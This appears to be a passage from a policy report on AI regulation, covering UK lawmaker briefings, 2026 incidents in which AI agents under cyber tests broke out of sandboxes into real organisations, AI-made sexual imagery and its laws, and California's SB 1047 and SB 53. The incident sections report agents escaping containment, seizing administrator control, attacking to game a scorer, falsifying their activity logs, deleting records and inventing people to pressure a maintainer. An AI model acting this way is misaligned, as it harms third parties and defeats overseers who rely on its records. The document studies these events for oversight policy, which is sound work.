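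The objection about China is stronger against a pause than against other rules. Ernst also wanted stronger safeguards. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design, although most Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China.

Security officials showed a similar pattern, disagreeing about how fast AI should advance while mostly supporting particular rules. Among Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. But 61% supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and 93% of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions wanted some kind of regulatory standard.

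### Briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, gave 140 introductory briefings to members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that many knew little about the subject. They were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to. Personal background, such as experience in computer science, affected the meetings more than party did.

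ControlAI asked the legislators to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, whose group works with ControlAI. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 in late July, so growth may have slowed.

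These figures suggest that information can make legislators more supportive of regulation, but they probably overstate its effect. People who accept a meeting are likely to be more receptive than those who decline, and campaigners present their own conclusions along with the facts. Legislators also risk less by signing than by voting. British legislators may find it easier to support limits than Americans do, because most of the companies affected are foreign.

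Legislators also rely on outsiders from beyond industry. When Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, he thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

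## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how late the public learned of them

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before deciding what safeguards it needs. They give it a practice target, usually on a network with no internet access. They also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous actions, so that the result reflects the model's full ability. In several of these tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond the practice target and entered the systems of real organisations. These incidents prompted the letters and hearings in Congress.

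The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table lists the dates for that case, four cases at Anthropic, and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

| Incident | When it happened | When the testers knew | When the public learned | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after early signs from May | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Both companies, with outside investigators for the agents' behaviour |
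| Three cases at Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic and the firm that built the tests |
| A fourth case at Anthropic | January | August | September | Anthropic |
| AISI's case | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI |

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

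In the first, second and fourth rows of the table, the testers told the public within about a week of finding out. The long delays came earlier, while nobody had noticed what the agents had done or understood what it meant.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI dates the first signs to May in its technical report. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet from tests that should have had no access to it, and an internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were again using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

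The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took it offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data.

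Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI learned from an alert that agents were breaking into its own research computers. The investigation uncovered Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same event.

OpenAI announced its involvement a day later, but the public did not learn until August that the trouble had started in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". It says the leaders who handled the July outage had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

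### What METR's investigation added

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their findings and OpenAI's technical report both appeared on 26 August.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how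 they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and easy to spot. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The falsification is still more troubling than stolen answers would have been, because companies use such tests and records to decide whether a model is safe.

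The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or answer three questions that METR had recommended asking in July: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

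OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A government investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

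### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

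In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

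Anthropic at first considered the cases closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' values. It changed its assessment in September, after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. In the replays, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and too ready to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It also disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed, and revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as copied them. Anthropic's quick disclosure in July had therefore made the incidents seem less serious to the public than they were.

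AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

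AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI has far more technical expertise than most government offices, and its staff study these models full time, but its precautions fell behind the models' capabilities.

### Evidence that only companies can see

People outside OpenAI, including legislators, could not have learned about this behaviour by using its products. The model responsible for most of the attack was an internal research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

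As the victim, Hugging Face could investigate its own systems. Its 29 July post-mortem contained more technical evidence than OpenAI's later report, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face could not see the agents' instructions, their reasoning or the earlier warnings at OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents.

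METR's president told senators on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, noted that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had needed OpenAI's consent, though that overlooks Hugging Face's own inquiry. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

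Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. Rival companies would also benefit, because they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable to protect trade secrets, and METR's own August report did not include the prompts or code used in its analysis.

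### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

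OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Access of this kind can reveal problems that the companies have missed. METR's *Updates* reports that an employee from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published that result in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. In March, METR had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

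But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous. Examiners have legal authority and a bank can't send them away, whereas an AI company can end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. METR runs on donations but also accepts access and free use of models from AI companies. It estimated that the free use was worth about $400,000 for the August investigation alone. Redactions can also be extensive, as they were in METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

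### Whether the incidents grew or companies looked harder

The break-ins were announced between July and September, but some had happened months earlier. Anthropic's cases went back to January, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. That report came out in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The announcements therefore came close together at least partly because companies had gone looking for cases. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as its four, so those records are unlikely to contain many other serious cases.

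The number of incidents can also rise because companies run more tests, even if the rate per run stays the same. Anthropic's first three cases came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. On AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

The evidence that severity increased is better. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and AISI had never before seen agents deceive real people so clearly without specific prompting. Still, more capable models are not always more reckless. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the expected harm from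 a newer model would still be greater if its harmful actions did more than 2.7 times as much damage on average.

Some of the harm did compound, with one incident making the next worse. In July, agents that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed rebuilt it. On 19 July, agents running on another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. In AISI's test, too, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. Each problem grew while nobody noticed it and ended once staff found it and shut down the affected tests or systems. This supports early detection more clearly than it supports limits on model capabilities.

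The known damage is modest so far. It consists mainly of stolen credentials, copied code and data, some deleted records, and the cost of investigation and repair. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### Faults in the tests

Some observers see these incidents as mistakes in test design that the organisations found and corrected without any new law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had different causes, that none occurred in ordinary commercial use, and that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong remedy. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar regards them mainly as containment failures that familiar security practices can prevent.

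Several findings support this. Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also found that mistakes in its instructions had made some tasks look impossible. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet.

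All three organisations acted quickly once they understood what had happened. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, Anthropic stopped its own on the day it found signs of internet access, and OpenAI halted all training of the main model involved on 25 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further changes.

But this explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they broke out, and did so again within days of the July repairs. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Removing impossible tasks from tests wouldn't be enough either, because ordinary users will give agents work that has no solution. In some of AISI's runs, agents broke the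 rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. That is hard to reconcile with a more cynical theory, mentioned by Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power.

### What a duty to report would have changed

A duty to report incidents would not have led Anthropic to disclose its cases before July, because the company didn't know about them. Earlier disclosure would also have required a duty to monitor the tests.

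At OpenAI, the effect would have depended on how the law defined an incident. The law might have required companies to notify a regulator within three days whenever agents under test took control of a system without permission. OpenAI found such a case on 5 July, so its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. The regulator could then have asked whether it was safe to continue the tests. If the law had covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until 20 July, the day before it told the public anyway.

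Reports can also warn other organisations. For example, Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and quickly found break-ins that nobody at Anthropic had noticed for months. But a warning helps only if people act on it. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, in a test with open internet access and no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked.

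The incidents have also led to lawsuits. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

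Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that voluntary investigators never see, but they can also discourage openness. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May, June and early July is useful evidence for anyone trying to prove the attack was foreseeable. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to publish less after the next incident, unless the law requires it to report what happened.

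## AI-made sexual images: a harm that grew before the law

The break-ins of 2026 did modest damage, and AI companies held most of the evidence about them. AI-made sexual images are a better test of whether a harm can grow faster than the law, because they have hurt real people for years, an independent charity has counted some of them since 2023, and several governments have passed laws on them. Some of the images depict child sexual abuse, and others show real adults, mostly women, who never agreed to them.

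### The yearly counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its analysts first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023, and it published its first research on them that October, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The table counts only imagery so realistic that UK law treats it like a photograph. A report usually concerns one web page, which can contain many images.

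| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The earlier figures come from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The 2025 figures come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The latest figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

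Reports rose nearly twelvefold in two years, from 42 to 491. That is about 3.5 doublings, or one every 6.8 months on average. Growth slowed from 4.6-fold in the first year to 2.5-fold in the second, although the first-year figure is probably a little too high because the IWF did not monitor AI imagery for the whole of 2023.

The trend in still images is very different. Their number fell by about 35% in 2025, then was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The rate in early 2026 was about 1.8 times the rate in 2024, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Videos, which had hardly existed in 2024, made up over 40% of the AI imagery that the IWF found in 2025. Counting only still images that year would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

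### Detection and reporting

A general rise in reports of abuse imagery explains only about 14 of the 298 additional AI reports, or 5%. The IWF (2026) confirmed 7% more reports overall in 2025, and at that rate AI reports would have risen from 193 to about 207.

It is harder to know whether analysts searched more for AI imagery in particular. The IWF's figures include the results of its own searches, and it warns against using them to measure how common the material is worldwide. In a hypothetical case where analysts doubled their searches for AI imagery and found twice as much as a result, reports in 2025 would have grown by about 27% without the extra searches, instead of 154%.

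Another error makes the counts too low. IWF analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggests so. As the images become more realistic, analysts probably mistake more of them for photographs. The data can't show which error is larger, so the 6.8-month figure measures how quickly the IWF's caseload grew and is only a rough guide to the growth of the harm.

Children's own reports, which don't depend on what analysts search for, also suggest an increase. Report Remove, a UK helpline for under-18s, received 397 reports in 2025 that included imagery the child believed was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026 (IWF, *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 2026). But children have been able to mark images as fake only since 2025, and their use of the helpline for all kinds of imagery had already been growing for at least half a year.

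### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, which it posted publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to classify 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

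The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk has sued, estimated a higher figure. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from about 11 days as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this implies about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million from that period. The Center also counted images of men and children, and of people in underwear or swimwear. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

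Both estimates are in the millions, although the researchers used different methods. They could not determine with either method how many images were illegal or whether the people shown had consented. The figure of 23,000 images also cannot be compared with the IWF's counts, because the IWF includes only material that is criminal under UK law.

Similar images had existed for years. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for them hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made them free and easy to produce on a large social network, and their number multiplied within days. This supports the premise that some harms grow with use, even when the technology has changed little.

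### From the first warnings to enforceable duties

In late June 2023 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US child-protection organisation, reported a "sharp increase" in AI-made abuse images, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI generated child pornography content*. The table shows how long after that warning the main legal measures took effect.

| Measure | Date | Months after the warning |
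|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act: first duties on platforms | March 2025 | 21 |
| US Take It Down Act becomes law | May 2025 | 23 |
| US platforms must remove images on request | May 2026 | 35 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make such images | December 2026 | 41 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. Congress passed it with support from both parties, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) note in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms had a year to set up a complaint process. They must now remove an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

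Realistic AI-made abuse imagery was already illegal in the UK when the government introduced a new offence in February 2025 covering the AI tools for making it. Pandey reports that by October 2026 it was illegal to adapt an AI model for this purpose or give such a model to others, and that developing one could bring up to five years in prison.

The EU added a ban to the AI Act, its general law on AI, on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). But the images themselves were not yet a crime in every member state. EU legislators were still negotiating a common criminal law in March 2026, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’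 of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

The US platform duties began after a delay of almost three years, and by then the IWF's caseload had grown nearly twelvefold. The delay was longer for adults, because the forum with 43,000 videos was already at its peak in 2023. The Grok episode came four months before the US duties and almost eleven months before the EU ban.

### What reduced the number of images

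Ordinary criminal law did not stop the growth. Realistic AI-made abuse imagery was illegal in the UK the whole time the IWF's reports were multiplying. The law still matters, because the IWF relies on it to get images removed and the police rely on it to make arrests. In the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the National Crime Agency says British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. Growth might have been faster without these arrests.

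The clearest fall in the number of images, a sharp one, came after X chose to limit Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January. The next week X banned requests for images of real people in revealing clothing, and Grok's public account then refused most of them. But neither restriction applied to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Conger and colleagues counted only public posts, so the total may have fallen by less than their count did.

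Regulators probably influenced X's decision. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation between X's two announcements and could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Several countries blocked Grok. No one can separate the effect of these measures from that of public anger, but Ofcom could threaten a fine only because Parliament had already passed a broad law on online safety. The investigation itself was slow, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it nine months later.

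There is little evidence yet on the newer laws. When the US platform duties began, the FTC (2026), which enforces them, opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to "nudification" services, which make fake nude images of people, but letters and complaints do not show how many images platforms have removed. Still images fell in 2025, the year the UK's first platform duties began, but videos increased that year and still images then rose to a new high.

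The EU ban has had even less time to work. On 2 December, the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which appeared to be gone, was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge any law, but the first results suggest that the ban's success will depend on action against sites run from abroad.

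### Narrow rules and rules for developers

The Take It Down Act supports the argument of critics of broad AI regulation, who want governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. It became law less than two years after the 2023 warning. Legislators didn't need to predict where AI was heading because there were already victims, and almost nobody defends what was done to them. The law also built on a familiar offence, publishing intimate images without consent. Few other AI harms are so easy to define or so widely condemned, so the Act's quick passage may be a poor guide to how fast legislators could respond to them.

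Under the Act, a platform has to remove an image only after someone asks, so a victim would first have to find each one. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it. At the rate Engadget gives for Grok, 190 sexualised images a minute, about 550,000 more would appear in that time. Because the rule covers publication, removing an image would not stop the chatbot from making another.

The UK and EU rules go further because, although they still concern one use, they also apply to the AI's developers and suppliers. Under the EU ban, providers must build in adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU, as Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. A similar duty might have prevented much of the Grok episode. A lack of safety research was not the obstacle, since X introduced its main restrictions within about two weeks of the surge and could probably have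 had them in place from the start.

The IWF wants the UK to make companies test AI models for such risks before release. The government has announced plans to let approved organisations test models, but the IWF says companies have no legal duty to run tests or share the results. In a March 2026 poll of 2,204 UK adults, which the IWF published as part of its campaign, 78% thought companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release.

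### Sudden and irreversible harms

Lawmakers had time to respond to this harm. The IWF, which already monitored abuse imagery, first warned about AI when its yearly count was still in the dozens, and each later count strengthened the case for legislation. If the first serious case of some other harm were a catastrophe, there would be no such series of smaller cases to learn from. The surge on Grok was sudden, but legislators already knew about this kind of harm, and X could restrict the chatbot within days because it controlled the account.

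The damage to a victim can be permanent, since copies of an image may reappear years after its removal. A law passed after the harm has begun can still help society by protecting people who have not yet been targeted. Such a late law would not help against a harm that affected everyone at once or a system that nobody could stop.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of this case to reverse. Several that could make video came out in 2025 and quickly became popular with offenders, according to the IWF. The UK can prosecute people who adapt or supply them to make abuse imagery, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

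## California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

Members of Congress could point to victims when they passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, but a year earlier California's legislature had tried to prevent AI harms that had not yet happened. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent disasters caused by AI models more powerful than any then in use. Eight of California's members of Congress told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

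### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 elementary calculations and cost more than $100 million, as well as large-scale retraining of such a model at a cost of more than $10 million. The cost condition excluded universities and most start-ups. It also meant that the bill could stop covering models of a given size as computing power became cheaper.

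Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer directly controlled. It would therefore not have covered copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

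From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general could have demanded the auditor's full report and sued developers over harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million.

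Legislators had already softened the bill. An early draft would have created a state body to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

The AI field was divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk. After some late amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. So did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who thought it would hurt academic research and open models.

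### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, raising two main objections. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also argued that it ignored how people would use a model. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes him as objecting to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

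The objection about size is a reason to cover more models or to choose them differently. But the law that Newsom signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The objection about use makes sense for a model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, where the danger depends on the setting. It is weaker for the break-ins of 2026. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype with no customers, so a law based on how customers use models would not have covered it.

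Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found this hard to reconcile with a veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spent $100 million on a model adopt safety protocols of their own choosing.

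Newsom's request for a trajectory analysis was reasonable, because in September 2024 there was little evidence of where AI was heading. METR did not publish its chart of task lengths until March 2025. But a governor who asks for that evidence should explain which findings would justify which rules, and Newsom did not. His demand could therefore have delayed a law indefinitely, whatever the evidence showed.

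### The expert report and SB 53

The delay lasted one year. Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question, and one of its three leaders was Li, who had opposed the bill. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess them, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. The experts found that, even since their draft in March, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons and that people could lose control of the models. They also warned that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last.

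Wiener sought to put these recommendations into law with a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models pass 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Those whose models pass 10^26 calculations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
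| Disaster to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Before release | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
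| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the emergency office; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Models used only inside the company | Safety plan and shutdown from before training | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

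SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan but sets no standard for what the plan must contain. It "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The state can fine a company for breaking its published plan, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little. It may also change its plan if it publishes its reasons. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

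The fines are also small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned $1 million about every 17 minutes.

SB 53 goes further than its predecessor in one respect. The regular summaries that companies send the state cover risks from internal use of their own models, which are often more advanced than anything on sale. But each company summarizes its own assessment, so the state learns only about risks the company has looked for.

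### How incident reporting worked in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

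Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the definition. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth requires all of the following:

1. The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
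2. This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
3. The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They think the attack arguably meets the second condition, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. In July, they were unsure whether it met the first, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

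METR and Redwood Research provided some of that evidence in their report on the falsified activity records on 26 August, 16 days after Snow had given the state's view. The report makes the first condition easier to meet, although the agents' main target seems to have been the automated scorer. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because the damage was modest and any link to a future catastrophe is a matter of judgment.

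Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, but it requires companies to report an incident only when there is already strong evidence that it was serious.

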